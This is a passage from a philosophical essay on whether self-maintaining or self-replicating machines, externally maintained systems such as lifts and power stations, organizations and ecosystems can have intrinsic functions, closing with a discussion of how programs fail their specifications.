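Suppose the robot's motors burn out at 150 degrees. If the designer entered a set point of 200, the motors would still fail at 150. The set point would be wrong, whatever the designer wanted, in the sense that following it would destroy part of the robot. Tying a variable to real breakdown therefore answers the complaint that the limits are arbitrary.

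Regulating the temperature of its motors does not make a robot depend on its own activity. The motors overheat only when they run, so they are safest switched off, whereas an animal's organs deteriorate if they stop working. A soft robot would have the same problem if its skin tore easily in use but lasted for years in a cupboard. Its body would be fragile but not precarious, because it would not need the robot's activity to persist.

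EcoBot-II, a robot that Chris Melhuish and colleagues built in the 2000s, gets its power from living microbes that break down food and produce electricity. Froese and Ziemke imagine a version that could gather enough food to keep the microbes alive. If it stopped foraging, the microbes would starve, and the robot could not start again without new ones. Froese and Ziemke still regard the need for food as imposed on the robot from outside, because the robot does not produce itself as an organism does.

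But they also suggest looking at foraging and energy production together. Foraging feeds the microbes and the microbes power the foraging, so each process would stop without the other. On this view, the precarious system is the loop they form, and the robot's body is only part of what the loop runs on. Christensen and Bickhard, whose theory starts from processes, could say that foraging has a function in this loop. The 2009 account makes this harder to say because it requires a system to produce distinct structures that help maintain it. The microbes grow and multiply, but nothing in the loop makes the robot's motors or wheels. If a wheel wore out, the foraging would stop and the microbes would die, unless somebody replaced the wheel or the robot could make another.

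## Would a machine that repairs or copies itself qualify?

A foraging robot that could make its own wheels would need a tool to make them, a way to replace that tool when it wore out, and so on. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann showed how this series could end by describing a machine that contains everything it needs to assemble another machine as complex as itself. But the machine's ability to copy itself is not enough for organizational theories, which require a system to maintain itself.

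### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of spare parts. It catches a part, tests whether this is the one its instructions call for, and throws it back if not. It joins the right parts until it has built a second machine.

The machine needs a description of itself to work from, which looks like a problem. If the description is part of the machine, it seems that it must contain a description of the description, and so on without end. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, explain how von Neumann avoided this regress. His machine has four components:

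1. a constructor, A, which builds whatever a description specifies;
2. a copier, B, which duplicates a description without following it;
3. a controller, C, which switches A and B on in turn;
4. a description of the constructor, copier and controller, written φ(A + B + C).

The controller first switches on the copier, which duplicates the description. It then switches on the constructor, which follows the description to build a new constructor, copier and controller. The machine attaches the duplicate description to these parts to complete the new machine. The description doesn't have to describe itself, because the machine copies it as well as following it. Biologists later found that cells both copy and follow their DNA. Freitas and Merkle match the constructor with ribosomes, the copier with the enzymes that copy DNA, and the controller with the molecules that switch genes on and off.

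If the description also covers another device, the machine will build that device into its offspring, and later generations can inherit chance changes in this part of the description. A population of such machines could therefore evolve, and their parts could have functions on the selected-effects account.

The organizational account gives a different answer, because the constructor does nothing for the machine that carries it. A machine with a broken constructor would have no offspring, but it would last as long as before. If its controller broke, nothing in the scheme would repair it. Being able to build a complete copy of itself doesn't mean a machine can repair itself. In von Neumann's more rigorous version, the machine exists on a grid of squares, each in one of 29 states, and can build a complete copy of itself in an empty region. However, NASA's *Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982)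 points out that the machine cannot detect the state of an arbitrary square, which severely limits its ability to repair anything, including itself. Conversely, a mule normally can't reproduce, but its heart still keeps it alive.

An organizational theorist could treat a whole line of copying machines as one system, as Saborido and colleagues do with parents and offspring. If each machine built a copy before falling apart, the constructors would help maintain the line, and the line would keep producing constructors. This is probably the best argument for giving functions to the parts of a copying machine, but it is open to Artiga and Martínez's objection that the account then becomes a theory about ancestors.

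It also takes the spare parts for granted. Von Neumann admitted that assuming them threw out half of the problem, possibly the more important half. In an extreme example from NASA, a robot could "reproduce" just by inserting a fuse into another robot of the same type that is otherwise complete.

### Counting what a machine can make

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team considered how a factory could copy itself without being given ready-made parts. They proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon, which would mine the soil, refine it, make parts and build more of itself. Nobody has built this factory, but the team's measure of its independence is useful. They called it closure, but unlike organizational closure, it concerns only how far a system can supply its own materials, parts and assembly techniques.

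A designer has to check whether the system can make every kind of part it contains, in sufficient numbers and fast enough. Fixing a shortfall usually means adding a machine, whose own parts may create new shortfalls, so the designer repeats the check until none remain. Speed matters for maintenance as well as for copying. Suppose a machine has 200 parts that last 1,000 days each on average. It must replace a part every five days on average. If it takes ten days to make one, parts will fail faster than the machine can replace them, even though it can make every part it has.

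For raw materials, NASA measured closure by weight. Let O be the fraction of the factory that consists of a certain element, I the fraction of lunar soil that does, and E the share of the element that refining recovers. To get enough of the element for each kilogram of new factory, the system has to process R kilograms of soil, where

R = O / (E × I)

Lunar soil contains about 14.4 parts per million of copper, and the team assumed that E was 0.93. If copper made up 0.1 percent of the factory (an illustrative figure), R would be about 75. A factory that processed only 10 kilograms of soil per kilogram of its own weight would get about 13 percent of the copper it needed. But if it had enough of everything else, its closure by weight would still be 99.9 percent.

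The team's lunar design used 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram for full closure. A factory with the same mix of materials as American industry used 84 elements and needed 2,984 kilograms. Both passed 90 percent closure at 14 kilograms or less. The team concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 percent and send the rest from Earth as "vitamins".

The percentage of its own parts that a machine can make does not show whether it can maintain itself. A machine might have 200 types of part and be able to make 180 of them, or 90 percent, but the missing 20 might include the motors and processors it needs to make the others. It can replace any of the 180 while these last, but once the last motor burns out, it can't make any of them. To find out which parts a machine can keep replacing, we can cross off the parts it cannot make, then every part it needs those to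 make, and so on, which in this case leaves nothing. If the missing 20 were decorative covers that no other part depended on, the machine could go on making all 180, though the percentage would be the same.

*Are self replicating machines feasible* defines full closure as a factory making all its own components and all the tools for making them. In practice, designers tend to import the parts that everything else depends on, because these are the hardest to make. Space Settlement Progress' *Self-replicating "living" machines for lunar settlement* describes a machine, planned by the engineer Alex Ellery, that might at first receive its electronic circuits, sensors and actuators (motors and other devices that move things) from Earth.

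### What machines have made and what people have given them

RepRap is a 3D printer that builds objects from layers of melted plastic, including many of its own parts. The RepRap project says the printer makes 70 percent of its own parts, and hopes to add circuitry, though not chips. Sells, Smith and colleagues, in *RepRap*, describe the rest as standard components that people can buy anywhere. Sells's doctoral thesis, *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, reports that the printer made a full set of its printable parts, which went into a working copy. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011), in *RepRap*, estimate that there were about 4,500 RepRaps by 2011.

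A plastic bracket in a RepRap 3D printer helps hold the printer in shape, and the printer can make more brackets. This is a small loop of the kind that organizational theories require. But the printer cannot install a new bracket, and it cannot make the motors that move its print head.

Modular robots, by contrast, can assemble parts but not make them. In 2005 Hod Lipson's group built a tower of four cubes that could bend over, pick up more cubes and stack them into a second tower. People supplied the cubes, each of which already contained a motor and a computer. Two years later a group at the University of Pennsylvania demonstrated a robot made of three clusters of modules. After being kicked apart, the clusters used cameras to find each other and joined up again.

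*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024), a more recent paper from Lipson's laboratory, describes robots built from bar-shaped modules called Truss Links. Each link is 28 centimetres long, can stretch to 43, and has a magnetic connector at each end. Three links formed a triangle and three others a star. These joined and folded into a tetrahedron, which picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, making it about two-thirds faster down a gentle slope. Some structures broke apart when they fell off a ledge and then rejoined, although several attempts failed.

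The experiment closest to self-repair began with a tetrahedron that had a link it used as a walking stick, and this link counted as "dead". The links are programmed to let go when their batteries run low. The tetrahedron attached itself to a spare link, dropped the dead one, toppled over twice to get into position and picked up the replacement. It had walked before it had a stick, so the repair restored its speed but did not save it from destruction.

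Wyder and colleagues say that a robot has a metabolism if it grows by its own abilities, with help only from robots made of the same components, and takes in only energy and robots or robot parts. This requires much less than Boden's strictest sense of metabolism, in which an individual produces its own body. Their robots are built from links that already contain two motors, a microcontroller and batteries. A person also controlled the links from a keyboard in all the physical experiments, sometimes by starting pre-programmed movements. When the team simulated links moving at random, none of the 2,000 runs produced a tetrahedron. They believe that more and longer runs would have produced one, but this is an extrapolation.

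### Schwitzgebel's robot

*Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, describes a robot that could maintain itself without an operator. He thinks engineers could build it with ordinary tools. It runs on solar power and moves towards light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart if it runs out of power. When it detects a fault in its leg, it orders a new part, scans it for compatibility and replaces the damaged one. It has three processors, so it can eject a faulty one and run on the other two until a replacement arrives. Sensors inside its plastic shell detect light coming through cracks.

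Schwitzgebel argues that this robot is minimally autopoietic, meaning that in a modest sense it continually produces its own components and boundary. He is answering the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who gives AI systems' lack of autopoiesis as one reason to doubt that they can be conscious. Schwitzgebel does not see why consciousness should require autopoiesis, but he thinks standard AI systems could be autopoietic anyway.

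Schwitzgebel considers the objection that the robot depends on shipments. He replies that people also depend on vitamins and amino acids that their bodies cannot make, and that they sometimes order these online. The robot could also do some manufacturing, for example by joining three components into a leg. Another objection is that the robot replaces parts only now and then, whereas an organism renews itself continuously. Schwitzgebel doubts that this matters, but he imagines a robot in an acidic environment that constantly has to renew its lacquer coating from a refillable bag. The final objection is that cells, organs and whole bodies all maintain themselves, while the robot does so at only one level. He sees no reason to require more, and adds that several robots could form a group that maintained itself by recruiting and ejecting members.

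The replies about continuity and levels are convincing, at least for functions. A tree grows new vessels each year, not every minute, and a bacterium has no organs or smaller cells inside it that maintain themselves. The three conditions don't require continuous renewal or self-maintaining parts.

Schwitzgebel also suggests that his desktop computer may already be minimally autopoietic. It draws power to maintain an orderly electrical state, checks itself for errors, updates its software and repels viruses. It gets new hardware indirectly, by leading him to install it. He says we could instead treat the electrical pattern as the system and the hardware as its environment.

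This suggestion is much weaker than the robot example. If the system includes the hardware, the computer does not produce or replace any of that hardware. If the system is only the electrical pattern, it depends, like the charge in a memory chip, on circuits that it cannot renew. Calling the circuits an environment does not change this, because they do most of the maintenance. Software that restarts itself is a separate case.

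### Does installing a part count as producing it?

The robot easily meets the condition about contribution. Its legs carry it to light, the light gives it power, and the power holds the robot together, including its legs. Its legs, shell and processors also do different jobs. The remaining question is whether the robot produces and maintains these parts or only installs them.

In Schwitzgebel's favour, the condition concerns types of part rather than individual parts. A body keeps its skin by replacing skin cells, and the robot keeps having legs by replacing legs. Animals also sometimes use ready-made parts. Certain sea slugs eat relatives of jellyfish, move the unfired stinging capsules into their bodies and use them for defence. Another animal made the capsules, but it would be odd to deny that they have a function in the slug.

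A critic can answer that the slug makes the sacs that hold the capsules, the gut that separates them from its food, and nearly everything else in its body. The capsules are an exception in a system that mostly produces itself, whereas all the robot's working components come from a factory. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, interpret closure as a circular organization of efficient causes, the things that do the making, through which living beings continuously produce and maintain the conditions of their own existence. They say people often confuse closure with feedback. The robot's ordering system is an example of feedback, since it detects a fault, acts and checks the result. But a factory makes the new motor, and the robot neither builds nor repairs the factory. Rubin and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can fully capture closure, but the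 factory objection doesn't depend on this.

The comparison with vitamins helps Schwitzgebel less than it seems to. On the 2009 account, a vitamin from food is like oxygen, useful but without a function because the body doesn't produce it. The same goes for a motor from a shop. The body does produce enzymes and tissues with the vitamin's help. Applied strictly, this rule also denies a function to the slug's stinging capsules. That is a reason to relax the rule for a few borrowed parts, but not necessarily for all of them.

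Joining three components into a leg is a better example for him, because the leg can walk and none of the components could. But the robot that inserts a fuse also turns something that cannot work into something that can. It seems to matter more how much of a part's ability to work comes from the system's own activity. That activity contributes almost nothing to the fuse's ability to work and a little to the leg's, since the factory has already determined how the joints bend and how strong the motors are. If the robot cut a wheel from a block of aluminium, its activity would contribute most of what makes the wheel work. NASA's milestones for a self-copying factory follow the same scale, with the factory duplicating itself first from parts and subassemblies, then from feedstock such as bars and plates, and later from raw materials alone.

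A robot that only replaces its motors with finished ones does not produce them, so their functions are still derived. The leg has some claim to an intrinsic function, because the robot assembles it and spends energy holding it in place. The lacquer coating has a slightly better claim, because the liquid in the bag protects nothing until the robot spreads it.

### What an engineer would have to add

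An engineer could strengthen these claims without making the robot able to copy itself or supply its own energy and raw materials, since animals don't supply theirs either. The robot also wouldn't have to make all its parts. A frame that outlasted the other parts could come from a factory.

The robot would have to make the parts that wear out, starting with the ones it uses to make other parts. In the machine with 200 types of part, adding ten more kinds of bracket would raise the score to 95 percent but change nothing important. Adding motors and processors would matter much more, provided that the machine could also make the tools for making them and could replace parts as fast as they wore out. It would have to find its own faults and repair them without a human operator. Its existence would also have to depend on this activity, as the existence of Schwitzgebel's robot does when its electromagnets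 hold it together.

Processors are the hardest part of this, because a modern chip factory is far more complicated than any robot. The engineer could instead simplify the robot until it could make the parts it needed. NASA mentions this option, suggesting components of very limited complexity. On the organizational account, a slow robot that made its own crude motors and simple switching circuits would have a better claim to intrinsic functions than a fast robot that relied on excellent parts bought from suppliers.

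## What follows when people do the maintaining?

Both a lift in an office block and a patient whose kidneys have failed depend on people to keep them going. The patient typically spends about four hours on a dialysis machine three times a week and would usually die within a couple of weeks without it, while the lift can often go for months between visits from a technician. If intrinsic functions required independence from such help, there would be a stronger case for attributing them to the lift's motor than to the patient's heart.

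Organizational theories avoid this result because they do not equate self-maintenance with independence. For Mossio and colleagues, a system only has to influence some of the conditions it needs. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on agency, describes autonomy as closure combined with openness to matter. On this view, getting electricity from outside does not count against the lift, but having people renew its ropes and brakes does.

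### Dependence and external maintenance

A system is merely dependent if it uses outside help to maintain its own parts. It is externally maintained if somebody else maintains them for it. When a lift's ropes stretch and its brake linings wear down, a technician replaces them, and carrying passengers only wears them out faster. The dialysis machine also does some external maintenance, since it takes over the filtering of the blood. But the patient's marrow still makes blood cells, the liver still makes proteins, and the heart still pumps blood to both. The distinction is therefore a matter of degree, though the patient and the lift differ greatly.

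A gut bacterium depends on its host for warmth, shelter and food, but it builds its own enzymes and membrane, so these have functions for the bacterium. The bacterium itself may also have a function for the host. According to *The Interactive Construction of Biological Individuality Through Biotic Entrenchment*, something taken in from outside can acquire a function if the host's organization maintains it and it makes a specific contribution, as a constraint, to maintaining the host. Some gut bacteria seem to meet both conditions. They turn fibre into butyrate, a fatty acid that the cells lining the colon burn as fuel. Burning it uses up oxygen and so keeps the colon nearly oxygen-free, which these bacteria need.

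Maize depends on people to spread its seed, because the kernels stay on the cob inside a husk. But once a kernel is in the ground, the plant grows its own roots and leaves. The farmer supplies water and fertilizer, and the plant turns them into its own tissue. A lift would be comparable if it could make its own new ropes from steel supplied by a technician.

### The usefulness loop

The lift contributes indirectly to its own upkeep. Tenants pay rent on the tenth floor because the lift carries people there, and the owner spends some of that rent on servicing the lift. If the building emptied, the technician would probably stop coming. We can call this the usefulness loop, in which a tool's effects lead people to keep it.

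The loop fits Larry Wright's formula for function. The lift is there because it carries people, and it carries people as a consequence of being there. It also comes close to satisfying an early organizational definition by Gerhard Schlosser, which Saborido and colleagues discuss. In simplified form, F is a function of X if, under certain circumstances:

1. X at one time is directly necessary for F a little later;
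2. F is indirectly necessary for X at a later time still;
3. the causal relations between them are complex.

A working lift carries tenants, whose rent pays for the servicing that keeps the lift working. This path through tenants, owner and technician is complex, but Schlosser limits his definition to systems that keep re-establishing their own states, so the lift qualifies only if the building and its people form such a system. Peter McLaughlin's version also requires that the effect be good for some system, and it gives functions to the parts of systems that have a good of their own. The lift's work is good for the owner, but the lift is not part of the owner, so this benefit does not give it a function on McLaughlin's account.

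The usefulness loop lacks the closure that a heart's loop has. The lift and its owner influence each other, but this is only feedback. *The Triadic Principle of Biology* holds that closure would require them to jointly produce and maintain the constraints that let them operate. They don't, because the owner could live on other income and the lift does not itself shape steel into ropes.

The loop also depends on what people want from the thing. An owner may preserve a broken lift because it is an antique, or scrap one that still works. By contrast, pumping helps keep a heart alive whatever its owner wants. A tool's usefulness can even shorten its existence. Lighting a fire destroys the match, though factories make more matches because matches light fires. Here the loop sustains only the supply of matches, as copying theories of artifact function predict. An AI agent that earned the money to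 pay for its own computing would also depend on what its customers wanted.

### A power station with its people

If the problem is that people outside the machine maintain it, we could redraw the system's boundary to include them. A power station is a better test case than a lift because it has permanent staff and more parts. The table counts a gas-fired station's staff, owner and suppliers as parts of the system and shows who maintains what.

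| Part | What it does for the rest | What keeps it going |
|---|---|---|
| Turbine | Drives the generator, whose output the owner sells | The crew inspects it and replaces worn blades |
| Maintenance crew | Keeps the turbine and pumps working | Wages and training from the station; homes and families outside it |
| Owner | Hires staff and orders parts | Income from electricity, and perhaps from other businesses |
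| Blade manufacturer | Makes new blades | Orders from this station and many others |
| Gas supplier | Delivers fuel | Payments from this station and many others |

*Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) represents a system as a graph of processes that enable one another, and shows that closure is built from cycles in the graph. Read this way, the map shows at least one cycle in the station. The turbine drives the generator, the owner sells the electricity and uses the money to pay the crew and buy blades, and the crew fits the blades to the turbine. Customers supply the money from outside, much as an animal's surroundings supply its food, so the system does not have to produce its customers.

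The turbine helps maintain this larger system, and the parts of the system do different jobs. The second condition is less straightforward, because its 2009 version required the system to produce the part as well as maintain it. The station did not build its turbine, so the system's boundary would have to include the manufacturer to meet that version. Moreno and Mossio later reworded the condition, and the version in *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups* requires only maintenance. A turbine that the station bought and its own crew maintains would meet this version.

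The crew is harder to fit into the system. A cell's enzymes exist only because the cell makes them, whereas a turbine engineer existed before she took the job and can leave it. Her wages help to keep her alive, but wages from another employer would do the same. One could answer that the parts of the system are jobs, not people, since the station maintains the job of turbine engineer by recruiting and training people to fill it. This makes closure more plausible, but the 2009 definition of differentiation requires patterns or structures that can be localized, and a job is harder to locate than an organ.

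Someone might also object that the station maintains nothing, since particular engineers do all the work. Cuciniello (2026), in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, reports that DiFrisco and Gawne make a similar argument about organisms, in which specific parts, such as neurons or genes, do the controlling that people attribute to the whole. If this objection succeeds, it applies to organisms as well as power stations, so it does not distinguish between them.

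The owner's purposes raise a different problem, because an intrinsic function must not depend on anyone's purposes for the system. Suppose the owner decides to shut down the station in five years and stops buying new blades. By the owner's standard, nothing is going wrong when the turbine deteriorates. But the deterioration threatens the station's operation whatever the owner wants, just as a failing heart threatens the life of someone who wants to die. This suggests that the station could have a standard of its own, but only if it is organizationally closed. A neglected washing machine will also stop working whatever its owner wants, and it has no standard of its own.

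If the station does achieve closure, the turbine's function is intrinsic to the station as a whole, people included. Relative to the machinery alone, the function is still derived, because people do nearly all the renewing. The staff could order another turbine if an explosion destroyed this one, for example, while the turbine has no way to replace staff who leave for good.

### Are organizations autopoietic?

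Maturana and Varela contrasted autopoietic systems, which produce themselves, with allopoietic ones, which produce something else. A car is allopoietic, and a power station seems to be as well, since it produces electricity. But producing something for others does not rule out producing oneself. A cow, for example, maintains its own body and also gives the farmer milk.

Researchers have disagreed since the 1970s about whether social organizations produce themselves. The British cyberneticist Stafford Beer argued that any cohesive social institution is autopoietic. Varela thought this was a category mistake, because an autopoietic system must literally produce its components, and most of the relations that hold an institution together are not relations of production. He proposed a looser notion of autonomy for such cases. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann still called social systems autopoietic,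 but he took their components to be communications, which give rise to further communications. In his theory, people belong to the system's environment. A turbine is not a communication, so it would not be part of the system or have an intrinsic function in it either.

*Sociotechnical Approach to Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence (E-GenAI)* (2024) repeats Limone and Bastias's view that business units are autopoietic but the enterprises that contain them are not. This view is hard to apply to a power station, where the maintenance department gets its budget and new recruits from other departments.

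*Causal symmetrization as an empirical signature of operational autonomy in complex systems* (2025) tries to test such claims by examining 50 open-source software systems. In a hierarchical firm, managers divide the work, and the structure of the product tends to mirror that division. Open-source projects have no such imposed division but still produce coherent software. The paper proposes that, as a project matures, the software's architecture comes to constrain what contributors do, as managers would in a firm. It calls the resulting pattern of influence causal symmetrization and treats it as necessary for closure, so a system without the pattern can be ruled out, but a system with it may still lack closure. The paper also suggests that mature projects have closure like that of living things, but explicitly presents this as provisional.

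### Lineages and ecosystems

Organizational theorists already allow systems larger than an individual organism. To explain the function of sperm, Saborido and colleagues argue that the time span one considers should depend on the function, which they call a question of "zooming". Closure involving the lungs shows up within seconds, because an animal cannot stop breathing for long. For the stomach it takes days, and for sperm more than one generation. Saborido and colleagues count parent and offspring as stages of one organization because the parent passes its organization on through a material connection. They rely on James Griesemer's view that in reproduction, parts of the parent become parts of the offspring.

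A lineage in this sense requires material connection, so a model of turbine is not a lineage. When a factory builds a second turbine from the drawings of the first, it copies the form but uses no piece of the first turbine. However, a power station that replaces its blades, pumps and staff a few at a time remains materially connected to its earlier stages.

Saborido and colleagues chose this route partly because Craig Delancey had criticized attempts to treat whole species or populations as self-maintaining systems, arguing that such groups have no clear boundaries or stable form. Saborido's group thinks ecosystems are better candidates. An ecosystem has no physical boundary either, but its members help maintain conditions that they all need, and the loss of one species can cause the loss of others.

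Nunes-Neto, Moreno and El-Hani developed this idea into a theory of ecological function. As *Ecosystem health and malfunctions* explains it, each constraint in an ecosystem must help produce another and depend on another for its own production. Even a non-living factor such as fire can belong to the system if the ecosystem controls it. In a savanna, for example, grasses fuel fires that kill young trees, which keeps the ground open for more grass. A volcanic eruption that burned the same trees would not belong to the system, because the grass has no influence on volcanoes.

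Nunes-Neto, Saborido and colleagues (2016), in *Function and normativity in social-ecological systems*, discuss farms, fisheries, gardens and cities, where people and ecological processes are tightly connected. If a farm can have closure, there is no obvious reason why a power station could not, but someone would have to demonstrate it. Odenbaugh, in *Ecological Functions in Ecosystem Ecology*, objects that ecologists rarely provide evidence of closure when they attribute functions, and he prefers the less demanding causal-role account. His objection also applies to the power station, since the table shows the dependencies but not how much each part would be impaired if the others disappeared.

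### Where to draw the boundary

Once farms and cities are candidates for organizational closure, it may seem that anything could qualify if we included enough of its surroundings. *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts* (2020) makes the related claim that the behaviour of biological and engineering systems becomes causally closed when one considers a large enough set of levels. Causal closure differs from organizational closure, but the claim shows why critics worry. If organizational closure also came simply from including more, it would tell us little about the things that had it.

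Holt sets out two limits that organizational theorists have used. The first, mutual dependence, requires each part to depend on another part and to have another part depend on it. This excludes the sun as part of a plant, because the sun does not need plants. It also excludes a virus that needs its host but does nothing for it. In the power station, it would exclude the gas field, and probably an investor who bought shares from somebody else and only collects dividends.

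The second limit is control, meaning that the system must be able to adjust the relations between its parts, as a body does when it raises insulin in response to rising blood sugar. Bich, in *The problem of functional boundaries in prebiotic and inter-biological systems*, likewise treats closure as a set of mutually dependent constraints that the system itself produces. Montévil and Mossio (2015) suggest using closure to mark the boundaries between interacting systems, so that we would find a boundary by tracing the dependencies rather than choosing it in advance.

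These limits exclude a lot, but Holt doubts that they can distinguish an organism from its surroundings. A beaver builds and repairs a dam, and the dam protects the beaver from predators. The dam also creates a pond, and the beaver eats the water plants that grow there. By the criteria of mutual dependence and control, the dam, the pond and the plants all seem to be part of the beaver. One could reply that the beaver controls its organs much more closely than its pond, but that would make the boundary a matter of degree.

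It seems better to accept overlapping systems of different sizes and to say which one a function belongs to. The dam may have an intrinsic function in the system of beaver and pond without being an organ of the beaver. Widening the boundary is then less worrying, because a verdict about a large system does not change the verdict about a smaller one inside it. Including the factory that supplies Schwitzgebel's robot might give us a system with closure, but most of the making would still happen in the factory. To find out whether the robot has functions of its own, we have to draw the boundary around the robot.

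### Symbionts and tools

Organisms also serve systems other than themselves, which might seem to put them in the same position as tools. The mealybug *Planococcus* carries a bacterium, *Tremblaya*, which has another bacterium, *Moranella*, living inside it. *Tremblaya* begins making the amino acid phenylalanine, *Moranella* continues the process and passes the product back, and the mealybug completes it. Holt describes relations like this as cooperative. Each partner has traits that serve a larger system and depends on that system for its own existence.

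In competitive relations, one organism exploits another, and no larger system benefits both. For example, certain parasitic barnacles castrate the crabs they live on and grow an egg mass where the crab's own eggs would be. The crab then grooms and ventilates the barnacle's eggs. Even male crabs do this, after developing a broader, female-like abdomen.

Holt argues that organizational theorists are wrong to say that all purposes in biology are intrinsic, since the crab's care for the eggs serves the barnacle. But she thinks such purposes differ in kind from those of artifacts. An artifact's purpose comes from its maker's intentions or, as Cuciniello describes it, from an idea of the whole in the maker's mind. The barnacle has no intentions and did not make the crab. The purpose of the crab's behaviour depends on the organization that maintains the barnacle and its descendants.

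Intentions separate the crab from a lift, but they are a less reliable guide with simpler artifacts. A spider makes a web that feeds it, presumably without any idea of the finished web. A fishing net may keep a fisherman alive in much the same way, although he does have a plan. The web and the net both serve a self-maintaining organism, so that alone cannot distinguish symbiosis from tool use.

A more important difference is that the crab still maintains itself while the barnacle uses it. The crab's abdomen protects the crab as well as sheltering the parasite's eggs. Castrating the crab is a success by the barnacle's standard and a failure by the standard of the crab's lineage, whereas a torn net is a failure only by the fisherman's standard. Holt similarly argues that a system can have a cooperative relation with a larger one it serves only if it already has purposes of its own. Maize meets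 that requirement, and so does the engineer at the power station, whose long shifts may be good for the station and bad for her. The turbine does not meet it, because running it too hard is a mistake only by the standard of the station or its owner.

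## What makes a program wrong, and whose standard does it fail?

A turbine that runs badly usually has something physically wrong with it, such as a cracked blade. But a program can go wrong on a computer that is in perfect condition and carries out every instruction, which makes it harder to say what has failed and by whose standard.

The word "program" can mean at least three things. The text is a series of instructions in a programming language, and Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, count even a sheet of paper with the instructions on it as a program. The type is what all copies of a program have in common. The running process is what happens when a particular computer carries out the instructions. A text can contain a typing error, and a process can stop because somebody unplugs the computer. Texts and types do nothing by themselves, so only a running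 process could maintain itself.

### A sorting routine that loses an item

Suppose a programmer writes this routine to put a list of numbers in order:

1. Start with an empty list called *result*.
2. Count the items in the input and call the count *n*.
3. For each position from 1 to *n* − 1, take the item at that position and insert it into *result* before the first larger number, or at the end if there is none.
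4. Return *result*.

If the input is 7, 3, 9, 2, then *n* is 4, and step 3 covers positions 1 to 3. The result grows from 7 to 3, 7 and then to 3, 7, 9. The routine returns this last list, which is missing the 2. (Many programming languages number positions from 0, which makes the last one *n* − 1 and may explain the mistake.) The computer has followed the text exactly, and any other computer would give the same answer.

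To call the routine wrong, we need a specification, a statement of what the program has to do. A specification for sorting requires the output to be in ascending order and to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. The list 3, 7, 9 meets the first requirement but not the second. Now suppose the numbers come from an instrument that adds a check number to the end of every list, and the specification requires the readings in order without the check number. The routine is now correct, even though its code is the same.

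Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, argues that nothing in a statement itself makes it a specification. His example is the definition of the greatest common divisor of two numbers as the largest number that divides both. By itself, this is just mathematics. It becomes a specification when somebody takes it to govern a program, and the program then has to change if it doesn't match the definition. But someone who found the program on a scrap of paper might run it a few times and guess that it computes greatest common divisors. The definition would then be a theory of the program, and the theory would have to change if the two didn't match.

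Someone who found the sorting routine in this way might first think it sorts lists, then notice the missing 2 and conclude that it sorts everything except the last item. This theory is true, and it doesn't imply that the routine has a fault.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* quotes Turner's earlier phrase that a specification has "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". People can take this authority away by revising the specification, for example if it would cost too much to meet or misstates what the client wanted. Turner also describes how a theory can gain this authority. Engineers often begin with a theory of what their clients need, test it in interviews, and eventually adopt it as the specification.

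On Turner's account, a program's norms are derived because a specification governs the program only if an agent treats it as doing so. A heart's norms don't depend on an agent in this way, according to the organizational account.

### Where a computation can go wrong

Turner also points out that running a program tests the compiler (which translates the text into machine instructions), the operating system and the hardware along with the program. A wrong answer can come from any of these, or from the people who decided what the program should do. Fresco and Primiero's *Miscomputation* (2013) classifies such errors by level and argues that malfunction, as philosophers of artifacts usually understand it, is only one type of miscomputation. The table applies their levels to a shop's program for sorting its products by price.

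| Level | What people or machines do at this level | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Functional specification | State what the system is for | The shop wants the cheapest product first, but the analyst writes "most expensive first" |
| Design specification | Plan a system that meets those requirements | The plan allows for 1,000 products, but the shop sells 5,000 |
| Algorithm design | Work out a procedure | The procedure stops one item early |
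| Algorithm implementation | Write the procedure as program text | The procedure covers all *n* items, but the programmer types *n* − 1 |
| Execution | Run the program on hardware | A cooling fan stops and the processor overheats |

Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025) explain in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* that the classification also distinguishes errors by kind. Mistakes are conceptual, as when an analyst misunderstands a client. Failures are material, as when a programmer understands the design but carries it out badly. Slips are errors in the use of the programming language, such as a missing bracket, and modern tools catch most of them before the program runs. Operational malfunctions come from hardware. These categories suit programs that people write, but programs shaped by training need separate treatment.

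The text of the sorting routine doesn't show at which level the error occurred. If the programmer had already written *n* − 1 in the notes, the algorithm was wrong. If the notes had *n*, the programmer introduced the error when writing the text. To find out, we would have to ask what the people involved meant to do.

An error at each level is a failure to meet the standard set by the level above. William Duncan, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that a program acts as a specification for the machine that runs it. An overheated processor fails by the standard of the program text, a faulty text fails by the standard of the algorithm, and so on up to what the client wants. The series ends with a person, the client, just as the series that starts with the fuel pump ends with the driver.

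A program can fail to meet its standard even when the hardware running it works as designed. Fagerberg (2022), in *Why Mental Disorders are not Like Software Bugs*, discusses David Papineau's example of a word processor that deletes a passage when the user tries to double-space it. The failure takes place in the hardware, where the program runs, but it isn't a failure of the hardware. Its designers made it to carry out instructions accurately, and it did. The program fails the standard set by the software's designers, who were different people and made it to double-space text.

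It isn't always clear whose wishes determine whether a program is working correctly. Buda and colleagues describe Tatsuo Horiuchi, a Japanese pensioner who began making pictures in 2000 with the drawing tools in Excel, Microsoft's spreadsheet program. In the same year Onel de Guzman, a student in Manila, used another Microsoft feature to write the ILOVEYOU virus, which stole passwords and spread by email. Neither use was in the specification, so a strict theory of levels treats both as incorrect. Buda and colleagues suggest that an unforeseen use should count as a miscomputation only if the specification explicitly forbids it. Buda and Primiero also argue that users have their own requirements, which may compete with the specification. A program can therefore be judged by several standards, all of which come from outside it.

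### Can software wear out?

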